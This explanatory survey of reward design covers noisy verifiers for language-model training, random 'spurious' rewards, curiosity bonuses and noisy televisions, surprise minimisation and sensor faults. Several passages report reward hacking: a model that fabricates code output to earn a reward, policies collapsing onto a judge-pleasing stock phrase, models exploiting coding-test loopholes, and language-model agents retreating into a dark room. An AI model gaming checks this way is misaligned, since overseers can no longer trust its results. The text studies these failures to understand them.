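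Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards for 40 percent of questions (J = 0.2) lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when just 30 percent were flipped (J = 0.4).

### When J fails to predict the outcome

J is an average over all wrong answers, so it cannot show whether the model has an easy way to produce the ones that the verifier accepts. Egashira and colleagues isolated this problem with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an error-free checker is easy to write. They then added one type of error at a time and trained two models for up to 500 steps. These are the percentages of new sums that each model solved afterwards:

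| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Error-free | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers in the usual format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
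| Accepts any answer with a certain programming term | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo still finished well behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The format error also did little harm, because the models could switch to another format. But when the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer soon earned a reward of 1. Learning then stalled because rewards no longer differed within a group.

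The two trigger words had very different effects because they led to different behavior. The model added the polite word to the start of an ordinary solution and still mostly calculated correctly. When it used the programming term, it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Training rewarded this every time, so accuracy fell from 20.6 to 0.6 percent. An error-free checker would have raised it to 85.6 percent.

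To measure this difference before training, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's "conditional advantage". They scored the starting model's answers with the error-free checker, computed each answer's advantage within its group, and averaged the advantages of the answers containing the trigger. A negative value means those answers are worse than usual. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and phrases with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear during training and do no harm. For example, two phrases had conditional advantages of −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8 percent of the starting model's answers and the second in 5.9 percent. Accuracy ended at about 2 percent with the first phrase and 89 percent with the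 second.

Before training, the checker with the harmful phrase would have looked good by J. Even if every answer containing the phrase was wrong, the checker accepted only about 15 percent of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, so J was about 0.85. That is close to the rule checker's 0.896 on MATH-500 and far above the 0.5 of the checkers with random errors. J can also be misleadingly low. Another checker rejected every answer in English, so its initial J was almost 0, but this only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive text that caused errors in language detection.

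The effect of a trigger also depends on how often it is rewarded. When the programming term earned a reward 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50 percent, the models stopped using the term and learned almost normally, since a correct answer earned a reward twice as often. An instruction-tuned model that never produced the term was unaffected even when the term always earned a reward.

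A lower error rate can make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses their checker accepted, so that it tolerated errors on only one side of the right answer. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the trained models did worse, probably because it pushed them toward consistent overestimates or underestimates.

Ordinary verifiers produce similar failures. In one run Gupta and Joshi describe, a model judge accepted a stock opening phrase, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became that phrase. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

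Flawed program tests can be less harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that their natural errors are task-specific and persistent, so the same wrong program passes every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the flawed tests in Zhang's experiment inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and the errors did not spread over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes one weak set of tests is usually useless on another problem, whereas a phrase that sways a judge may work on every question.

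Some coding environments do have a loophole that works across problems, and how often a model exploits it at first is a poor guide to how soon exploitation will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Some models that exploited a loophole more often at the start took longer to begin exploiting it in half of their attempts. For the same starting model, that point came sooner with more attempts per problem or when training moved from easy problems to hard ones, and the learning rate also changed the timing.

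### Why random rewards can raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding answers by coin toss raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4 percent. Correct and wrong answers were equally likely to earn 1, so J = 0 and accuracy should not have changed systematically. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from these rewards or got worse.

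Random rewards can change a policy because, in any group of answers, some score above average by luck and training reinforces them. Over many groups these changes should roughly cancel out, although a single run can drift a long way. Consistent improvement needs something that favors useful behavior, and researchers disagree about what that is.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code without running it. Before training, it did so in about 65 percent of its answers, and 60.9 percent of those answers were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. After training, the share of answers with code exceeded 90 percent, even with spurious rewards. This increase explains only part of the gain in the overall score. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, using code in 90 percent of answers would have raised the score to 57.6 percent, and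 using it in every answer would have raised it to 60.9 percent. The actual score was about 70.8 percent.

The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is a 20 percent increase, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1, but a rare token can. Clipping therefore restrains rare behavior more than common habits, and for this model, writing code is a common habit that helps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. Its alternative explanation is that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards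 to reinforce.

Memorized test questions are another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama. Gupta and Joshi report that it found Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the models' training data ended, rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

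Some of the apparent gain may also come from understated starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported a score before training that was much too low. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced part of the improvement without any training.

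Memorized questions cannot fully explain why random rewards raise scores, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its original training. At the end of the main stage, random rewards added 4.3 points on average and correct rewards added 79.5. Shortly into the next stage, which used more carefully selected data, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Most of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5 percent to between 59 and 77.5 percent. But across twelve versions from that stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 for only three.

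Mao and colleagues then trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier version 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. Since the rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models themselves, not from the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident. The researchers also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In one run, the score on real problems still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction as well, scores stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Training may simply have made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already work out.

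Whatever the cause, it cannot be information in the reward. Mao and colleagues prove this by imagining a different answer key. Training never uses the key, so the same random draws would produce exactly the same trained model with either key.

A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that a reward distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A fairer test compares training on that reward with training on random rewards, using several model families and questions written after the models' training data ended. On MATH-500, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues' majority-vote reward added 27.1 points on the same test, only 5.7 more than random rewards.

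## Novelty and prediction error as rewards

An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives, even an accurate one. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the environment's only reward was 1 for reaching the last room. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached the room, while those also rewarded for observations they had predicted badly usually learned to reach it every time.

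The extra reward is called an exploration bonus. The agent trains on the sum r_t = e_t + β i_t, where e_t is the task reward at step t, i_t is the bonus and β sets the bonus's weight. The bonus is a self-generated signal meant to be high where there is something to learn, but it can be high for other reasons too.

### How the bonuses work

The simplest bonus counts visits. If the agent has been in state s a total of n(s) times, the bonus is

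i = 1/√n(s),

or sometimes 1/n(s). With the square root, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Counting works on a small grid, but a robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so nearly every image would count as a first visit. "Pseudo-counts" get around this with a model that gives each observation a probability. If seeing an observation once more barely changes its probability, the agent has in effect seen it many times.

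A prediction-error bonus uses a world model f:

i_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖².

Here x_t is the current observation, a_t is the action, and φ turns the next observation into the features that f predicts. The features can be the raw pixels or a compressed description of them.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the prediction of the future. Random network distillation (RND) gives the same observation x to two networks. The first, h, has random weights that never change. The second, ĥ, learns to copy the first one's output, and the bonus is its remaining error:

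i = ‖ĥ(x) − h(x)‖².

The output of h has no meaning, but ĥ copies it better for observations that resemble its training data, so the error indicates how unfamiliar an observation is. The researchers tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. Their best agent, trained on the game's own rewards plus the bonus, often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Earlier methods without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of them.

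### Why predictions fail

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error. Here they are for the robot that clears the table:

| Source of error | Example | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little data | The robot has never opened this drawer | Opening it a few times |
| Randomness | A curtain flutters in the wind | Nothing |
| A model that is too limited or lacks information | No sensor shows whether the dishwasher is full | A larger model or another sensor |
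| Failed optimization | Good network weights exist, but training has not found them | Better training |

Only the first is a reason to explore. The trouble is that the agent observes only the total error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard decomposition to make the same point:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

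Noise is the spread of real outcomes around their average. Bias is the distance between that average and the model's typical prediction. Variance is how much the prediction depends on which data the model happened to receive, and it is the part that more experience reduces. An agent looking for high variance can easily end up where noise or bias is high instead, because both also raise the total prediction error.

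### The noisy television

Suppose one room of a building contains a television on which every pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random. At first the corridors and the television are equally new, and both give large errors. After some exploring, the world model predicts the corridors well, so their prediction-error bonus falls toward zero. For the television, the model learns that the best guess for every pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 per pixel. The television now gives a larger bonus than any familiar place, and training strengthens the actions that bring it into view. The agent then sees more static, from which its model learns nothing, and less of the rest of the building.

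In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put such a television into their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning with both types of features they tested, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The channel-changing action matters because it lets the agent produce randomness at any time.

No such trap appeared in the same study's video games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found one in Bank Heist, where a getaway car drives through mazes robbing banks. Leaving and re-entering a maze moves the banks to random places, and the agent's world model could not predict when dropped dynamite would explode. The curious agent therefore kept leaving, re-entering and dropping dynamite. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the game score rose while the car covered less of the maze. In *Curiosity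 in Hindsight* (2023), Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues tested a different curious agent on Bank Heist, and the trap kept its score low. The score is evidently a poor measure of exploration in this game.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves, for a simple machine, that better learning would not solve the problem. The machine has a display and an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent switches the machine on, it makes a choice that it can't reverse. It can inspect the alarm, which tells it whether a ring is ever coming, but the display then stays dark for good. Or it can skip the inspection and watch the display, which keeps showing random digits and colors. The agent already knows the display's probabilities, so it learns nothing by watching.

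With a bonus for surprising observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection at any discount rate, even though the agent's forecasts are the best possible given its prior beliefs. A count bonus leads to the same choice over any horizon of at least 64 steps, because almost every observation after an inspection is the same, while a running display keeps producing all four possible observations. An agent that skips the inspection can't make up for it by waiting, because the alarm might still ring later however long it has been silent.

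### Loose cables and dead sensors

A prediction-error bonus treats noise from a robot's own sensors the same way it treats a noisy television in the room. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) models the next observation as o′ = g(s′, a) + ε, where g depends on the new state s′ and the action a, and ε is noise unrelated to either. Sensor noise is one of the paper's examples of ε, so the same term covers both a camera fault and a television.

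Suppose the cable to the table robot's wrist camera is loose, and the image breaks up into static whenever the arm bends sharply. The world model can learn that a sharp bend causes static, but not which pixels will be white, so the policy can keep earning a bonus by bending the arm. If the bending loosens the cable further, the bonus becomes easier to get. RND has a similar weakness if it receives the camera image, because each frame of static is a new image.

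A sensor stuck at one value has the opposite effect. Its reading is predictable, so it produces no bonus and the agent has no reason to investigate it. The bonus also gives no signal about a harmful state once that state is familiar. If a gearbox grinds the same way on every turn, the world model soon predicts the grinding and the bonus disappears, but the damage continues. The bonus is never negative, so it doesn't discourage the grinding.

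### Separating noise from novelty

One way to remove the reward for noise is to predict only what the agent can control. According to Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Pathak and colleagues proposed this in 2017 with the example of an agent watching leaves move in the wind. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The leaves don't help with that, so the network's features can leave them out, and the world model predicts only the features. The method assumes that the noise is unrelated to the agent's actions, so it fails for the television with a remote control and for the loose cable, where static is good evidence of what the agent just did. The features may also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

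In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress, the drop in prediction error after the model trains. Static should earn nothing because its error never drops for long. But progress is hard to measure, because one training step can reduce the error on the frame it has just used, even if that frame was pure noise. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update. Their bonus is that expected error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove that the bonus is zero when the model has learned nothing, assuming the noise is independent and has a bell-shaped distribution.

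Rewards for learning can also favor a slower source that reveals less. Viteri and colleagues compare a source that reveals four unknown bits at once with one that reveals only three of them, one at a time. Suppose the reward is the total change in the agent's probabilities for the sixteen possible answers. The first source raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a total change of 1.875. The second changes the probabilities by a total of 1 with each bit, so it earns 3. Rewarding the reduction in uncertainty avoids this problem because the first source then earns 4 bits and the second earns 3. That reward also favors the inspection in the alarm example, provided later rewards are discounted.

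Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. Their world model predicts both the next observation and the variance around that prediction, and the bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance. In simulated rooms with a noisy television that the agent could switch on, an agent with this bonus explored almost as well as it did without the television, while an ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer places. The method assumes that the predicted variance captures only noise, not errors that the model could learn to correct. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that this separation isn't guaranteed and that the variance estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data, which is what an exploring agent collects.

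Jarrett and colleagues explain their approach with a bet on a die. If you bet on a six and lose, you could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards you can infer that the die showed one to five, and then the loss follows from the rules. Their model also gets to look back. A network examines what happened and produces a summary z, and the world model has to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and z. The bonus is

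i = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence of z on the state and action,

where λ sets the balance. For a television, z can carry the static, so nothing is left to reward. The second term is there to stop z from simply copying the whole outcome, which would hide the learnable part too. The proof that the bonus eventually vanishes assumes that the networks can represent the real process exactly. In practice, the algorithm estimates the dependence from below, so some predictable information may slip into z without a full penalty.

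In a small maze where one action filled the view with random pixels, Jarrett and colleagues' agent with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. The same agent without hindsight chose the noisy action endlessly, and RND also did much worse than it did without noise. The researchers also tested Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", which means the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random. When trained on the bonus alone, the agent with hindsight explored most of the rooms, while the agent without it made almost no progress. The researchers ran each agent three times.

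Tinker and colleagues reward an agent according to how much an observation changes its world model's estimate of a hidden state. Static should hardly change that estimate, and in simulated mazes their agents resisted noise that hindered agents rewarded for prediction error. The method relies on the model learning to keep the noise out of its hidden state.

Hou and colleagues tested several bonuses on MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many it reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation. The ensemble in the table rewards disagreement among several world models. For pure noise, this disagreement should fade as the models converge on the same average.

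| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress was the most robust to noise, but without noise it covered less than two of the other methods. Using the features the agent controls gave nearly the best coverage without noise and the worst with it, as expected when an action triggers the noise. These results are averages of five runs on a small problem, with fairly wide variation between runs, and Hou and colleagues were comparing their own method with others. They describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

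### Subtracting a learned error floor

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the total improvement that training will bring. Suppose the agent makes some transition at step t, and let e(θ_k) be the world model's error on it after k updates. If training ends after T + 1 updates, the improvements add up to

[e(θ_t) − e(θ_{t+1})] + [e(θ_{t+1}) − e(θ_{t+2})] + … + [e(θ_T) − e(θ_{T+1})] = e(θ_t) − e(θ_{T+1}).

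The intermediate errors cancel, so what the agent can still learn from the transition is the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training, the transition's floor. The floor is unknown during training, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from the errors the world model makes just after each update. The bonus is the current error minus the critic's estimate, with negative values set to zero. It equals the ordinary prediction-error bonus if the estimated floor is always zero, and Schmidhuber's learning progress if the estimate is the error after one update.

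The test used a 30 × 30 grid in which every cell showed 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always showed the same pattern. In the right half, the pixels were drawn at random on every visit, so even the best prediction, 0.5 for each pixel, was √(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07 away from the real image. Agents started on the random side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the world model's average error on the left half, in five runs for each bonus.

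| Bonus | Final error on the left half | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Critic, as a lookup table | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Critic, as a network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
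| True floor, known in advance | 1.736 | 95.3% |

The prediction-error agent learned almost nothing about the left half because it spent nearly all its time with the static. RND did almost as badly when it received the pixels but fairly well when it received the agent's position. Randomness can still be a problem for RND because its input can be an endless supply of new images, even though the fixed target network's output is completely determined by that input. The RND paper had argued that using such a target avoids the problem.

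A random walk beat four of the bonuses. The learnable half was next to the starting point with no walls in between, so wandering was unusually effective, and Bhaskara and Wang expect it to do much worse in a real maze. They attribute the visit-count bonus's poor result to time wasted in the random half. But the agent with that bonus spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the random walker did, and its error was more than twice as high. The lookup-table critic did well with only 32 percent of its late steps there. How an agent spreads its visits over the cells, and when it makes them, must also matter.

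The network critic's estimate came within 5 percent of the true floor for random cells by step 400, long before the world model had finished learning. If the critic sets a floor too low, the bonus stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data to correct the estimate. Setting a floor too high looks harder to fix, because the bonus drops to zero and the agent has little reason to return. The floor also includes whatever this world model can't learn, so the agent will tend to avoid things that are merely too hard for the model. Bhaskara and Wang have so far tested the method only on this grid. Their comparison included one-step learning progress, but not ensemble disagreement, estimated noise, hindsight or features limited to what the agent controls.

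### Contact forces

An agent that could estimate noise perfectly would still be rewarded for damage whose results it can learn to predict, such as the first few plates a robot smashes. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game had ended, so that agents would avoid death "only if it is boring". The agents mostly avoided dying, because death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they already knew well. A physical robot isn't reset when it breaks a plate, and the broken plate gives it new things to look at.

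Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured contact forces in a simulation of a robot hand with touch sensors and a block. They defined impact as the increase in force from one time step to the next, max(0, f_{t+1} − f_t), because applying 20 newtons all at once is more likely to break something than building up to it over several seconds. When a prediction-error bonus was the only reward, the largest impact in a rollout was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding a penalty for impacts reduced this to between 0 and 5 newtons, but the hand then mostly tried unusual poses and made little contact with the block.

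When the hand's task was to press the block with more than 5 newtons, agents trained on both the task reward and the penalty met the penalty first and learned to touch nothing. Making the agent curious about the penalty itself fixed this, but a general prediction-error bonus did not. A separate network predicted the penalty, and the agent earned a bonus for that network's errors as long as the impact was small. These agents learned to press the block gently, and they learned as quickly as agents trained without any penalty. They also learned to press a fragile block that broke at impacts above 3 newtons, which agents trained on the task reward alone never managed.

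The results were similar on a physical Shadow Hand, with three runs per method. Agents using Pathak and colleagues' bonus, with its features limited to what the agent controls, did not consistently solve the task, and their contacts often exceeded 5 newtons. Later work on noisy televisions, including Hou and colleagues' and Bhaskara and Wang's, measured coverage, game scores or prediction error, so we can't tell from it whether the newer bonuses lead to gentler contact. In Huang and colleagues' design, the gentleness came from the impact penalty. They class the penalty as an intrinsic signal, like pain, but it is a fixed function of the hand's touch-sensor readings, so the same impact draws the same penalty throughout training. The curiosity about the penalty relied on the same sensors, so if a fingertip sensor stuck at zero, that finger would lose both signals.

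## Predictability as a reward and surprise as a fault detector

A self-generated signal can also reward an agent for seeing what it expected, which is the reverse of a novelty bonus. If a model gives an observation the probability p, the observation's surprise is −log p. This is zero for a certain event and grows as the event becomes less likely. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", trained agents on the reward

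r_t = log p_{t−1}(s_t).

Here s_t is the new state, and p_{t−1} is a model of the states the agent has visited in the current attempt. The agent refits this model after every step.

Suppose the table robot's model only counts how often the kitchen light is on, and the light was on in nine of the first ten steps. Another step with the light on gives a reward of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, and a dark step gives ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. But if the light stays off for the next 90 steps, 91 of the 100 steps have been dark, and each further dark step gives about −0.09. Because the model keeps learning, anything that lasts long enough stops being surprising.

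### The dark-room objection

The easiest way to earn this reward is to find a place where nothing happens and stay there. Critics have raised the same objection to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of the brain which holds that living things perceive and act to keep surprise low. (Free energy is an upper limit on surprise that is easier to compute.) Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The information theorist argues that if surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, an animal should go to the nearest dark room and stay there.

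The physicist replies that surprise also depends on the animal's model. H(s) measures how varied the sensations s are, and H(s|m) is their average surprise under the model m. A dark room has a low H(s), but its H(s|m) can be high. Suppose an animal's inborn model gives light a probability of 95 percent at any moment, and experience can't change that. Each moment of darkness then has a surprise of −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, even though nothing in the room varies, while each moment of light has a surprise of −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05. Outdoors, where it is light 95 percent of the time, the average surprise is only 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.0 ≈ 0.2, so the animal should leave the room. Friston and colleagues point out that some animals do live in caves, and that these animals have evolved models in which cave conditions are likely.

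This reply depends on expectations that experience doesn't overwrite. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, object that a hungry person in a dark room could predict the growing hunger, so prediction alone gives no reason to eat. One could add a built-in prediction that people don't stay in dark rooms, but such predictions could explain any behavior. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that some predictions, such as adequate blood sugar, are held so firmly that the body acts to make them true instead of revising them. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, then imagine a room with a drip and a thermostat that meet all such needs, and doubt that anyone would stay. They also argue that calling a prediction optimistic already assumes that the agent wants something.

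Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, give another reason to leave, which is that exploring now makes for better predictions later. They propose that organisms minimize expected free energy, which Tinker and colleagues write in a form equivalent to

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-probability of the observations).

The information gain gives an agent a reason to leave the room as long as it has something to learn outside. The other term expresses the agent's preferences, because its probabilities describe what the agent expects its life to be like. In the reinforcement learning version that Tinker and colleagues describe, the task reward replaces this term. That supports Sun and Firestone's suspicion that the theory needs desires under another name.

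A machine has no built-in expectations unless someone supplies them. Furutanpey (2026) notes in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* that Friston's reply therefore doesn't apply to a reward without preferences. In a few experiments, Berseth and colleagues supplied some expectations by starting the model with chosen layouts of the block-stacking game Tetris, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble them. The reward in these experiments reflected a designer's goal as well as the agent's own experience.

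### When the surroundings won't stay still

Low surprise can be a useful goal without such help if the surroundings are unstable, meaning that unexpected things happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, new blocks keep falling, and a careless player's board fills up in ever-changing ways. Berseth and colleagues trained agents to play it with low surprise as the only reward. The agents learned to clear rows, which keeps the board familiar, and eventually played without dying, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. In the shooting game Doom, agents with the same kind of reward learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, while agents with novelty bonuses jumped off.

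The researchers measured instability by comparing the entropy of the visited states, roughly how varied they were, with that of an agent acting at random. In Tetris, minimizing surprise lowered the entropy by 11.9 and an RND bonus, which rewards novelty, raised it by only 1.5, so random play already produced almost as much variety as novelty seeking. In Berzerk, minimizing surprise lowered it by 2.9 and the RND bonus raised it by 17.2. Little happens in Berzerk unless the agent acts, and Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most games of that type.

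In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a surprise-minimizing agent showed the dark-room problem in practice by standing still in an unchanging maze. In another world, with randomly moving butterflies, the same method taught the agent to catch them, since each catch left one less thing moving. An agent rewarded for high surprise found the goal of the maze and avoided the butterflies. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, later found a similar dark-room retreat in language-model agents rewarded for accurate predictions.

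Hugessen and colleagues therefore built an agent that chooses before each attempt whether to minimize or maximize surprise. A separate learning rule favors the choice that moves the entropy furthest from that of random behavior, in either direction:

feedback = |H_agent − H_random| / H_random.

The agent consistently found the goal in the maze. But the feedback measures how much the agent can change its surroundings, not whether the change is good, so a destructive act such as smashing every plate in a kitchen might score very well.

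A surprise-minimizing agent may also fail to look for a calmer place. In a simulated haunted house, Berseth and colleagues' agent had to pass through doors in unfamiliar positions to escape its pursuers. It reached the safe room only after the researchers added a visit-count bonus.

### Four broken sensors

A broken sensor changes the agent's observations without changing the world, and whether this raises or lowers surprise depends on the fault. Suppose the table robot's gripper has a distance sensor, and the world model predicts the sensor's reading from correct joint angles. When the sensor works, its readings scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The model keeps learning: it adds a correction to each prediction, then adjusts that correction by 5 percent of the new error.

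If the sensor suddenly reads 20 mm too high, the first error is about 20 mm. Each update removes 5 percent of what is left, so after k readings the average error is

20 × 0.95^k mm.

The prediction error is less than 5 mm after 28 readings and less than 1 mm after 60. The sensor is as inaccurate as before, but the model now predicts the wrong reading.

Slow drift may never cause a noticeable error. Suppose the sensor's fault grows by 0.01 mm with every reading. The correction lags behind until each update removes as much error as the drift adds, which happens when

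0.05 × lag = 0.01 mm, so lag = 0.2 mm.

After 10,000 readings, the sensor is off by 100 mm, but the average prediction error has stayed within 0.2 mm, a fifth of the normal scatter.

By contrast, learning cannot remove the error caused by random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 mm raises the average squared error from 1 to 1 + 10² = 101 mm², so a typical error stays at about 10 mm for as long as the fault lasts.

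A sensor stuck at 100 mm causes no unusual prediction error while the gripper stays about 100 mm from the table, but it causes large errors when the arm moves. The simple correction can't remove these errors, but a neural network can by learning that the reading is always 100 mm. Its error then falls to zero, which is lower than with a healthy sensor.

| Fault | Model that has stopped learning | Model that keeps learning |
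| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuck at 100 mm | Large errors whenever the arm moves away from 100 mm | Errors rise, then fall to zero |
| Random noise of 10 mm | Errors stay near 10 mm | Errors stay near 10 mm |
| Constant offset of 20 mm | Errors stay near 20 mm | Errors jump, then return to normal |
| Drift of 0.01 mm per reading | Errors grow, passing 5 mm after 500 readings | Errors stay almost normal |

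With low surprise as the reward, the robot would eventually earn more with the stuck sensor than with a working one, and less with the noisy sensor. If the noise comes from the loose camera cable that earned a curious robot a bonus, this robot learns to keep its arm straight, which protects the cable but may leave some plates out of reach.

To catch offset and drift, an engineer could keep a copy of the world model that no longer learns. However, its surprise signal would also persist after a harmless change, such as a new table of a different height. Both the learning model and the fixed copy need the joint angles as independent evidence. If either model predicted each reading only from the previous one, a constant offset would cause only one 20 mm error, even without any learning, because every later reading would contain the same offset.

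### Ignoring the most surprising sensors

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use surprise to decide which sensors an agent should ignore. Most of their agents use DreamerV3, a world model that keeps a summary h of the past and estimates the hidden state z of its surroundings. It predicts z before taking in the new observation x, and updates its belief afterwards. Surprise here is the KL divergence between the two:

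surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)],

where p is the prediction and q the updated belief. This measures how far an observation moves the model's belief, so it can differ from the error in predicting the sensor's reading. Suppose the model gives a 90 percent probability that the road ahead is clear. If a camera image raises this to 95 percent, the divergence is about 0.02. If the image lowers it to 10 percent, the divergence is

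0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76.

When surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for the subset of sensors that gives the lowest surprise. Testing every subset of seven sensors would take 127 evaluations. A faster procedure calculates the surprise of each sensor alone, then removes sensors one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and recalculates after each removal. It then uses the belief with the lowest surprise of all those it calculated. Since a missing sensor could itself be surprising, the researchers blank out random sensors while training the world model.

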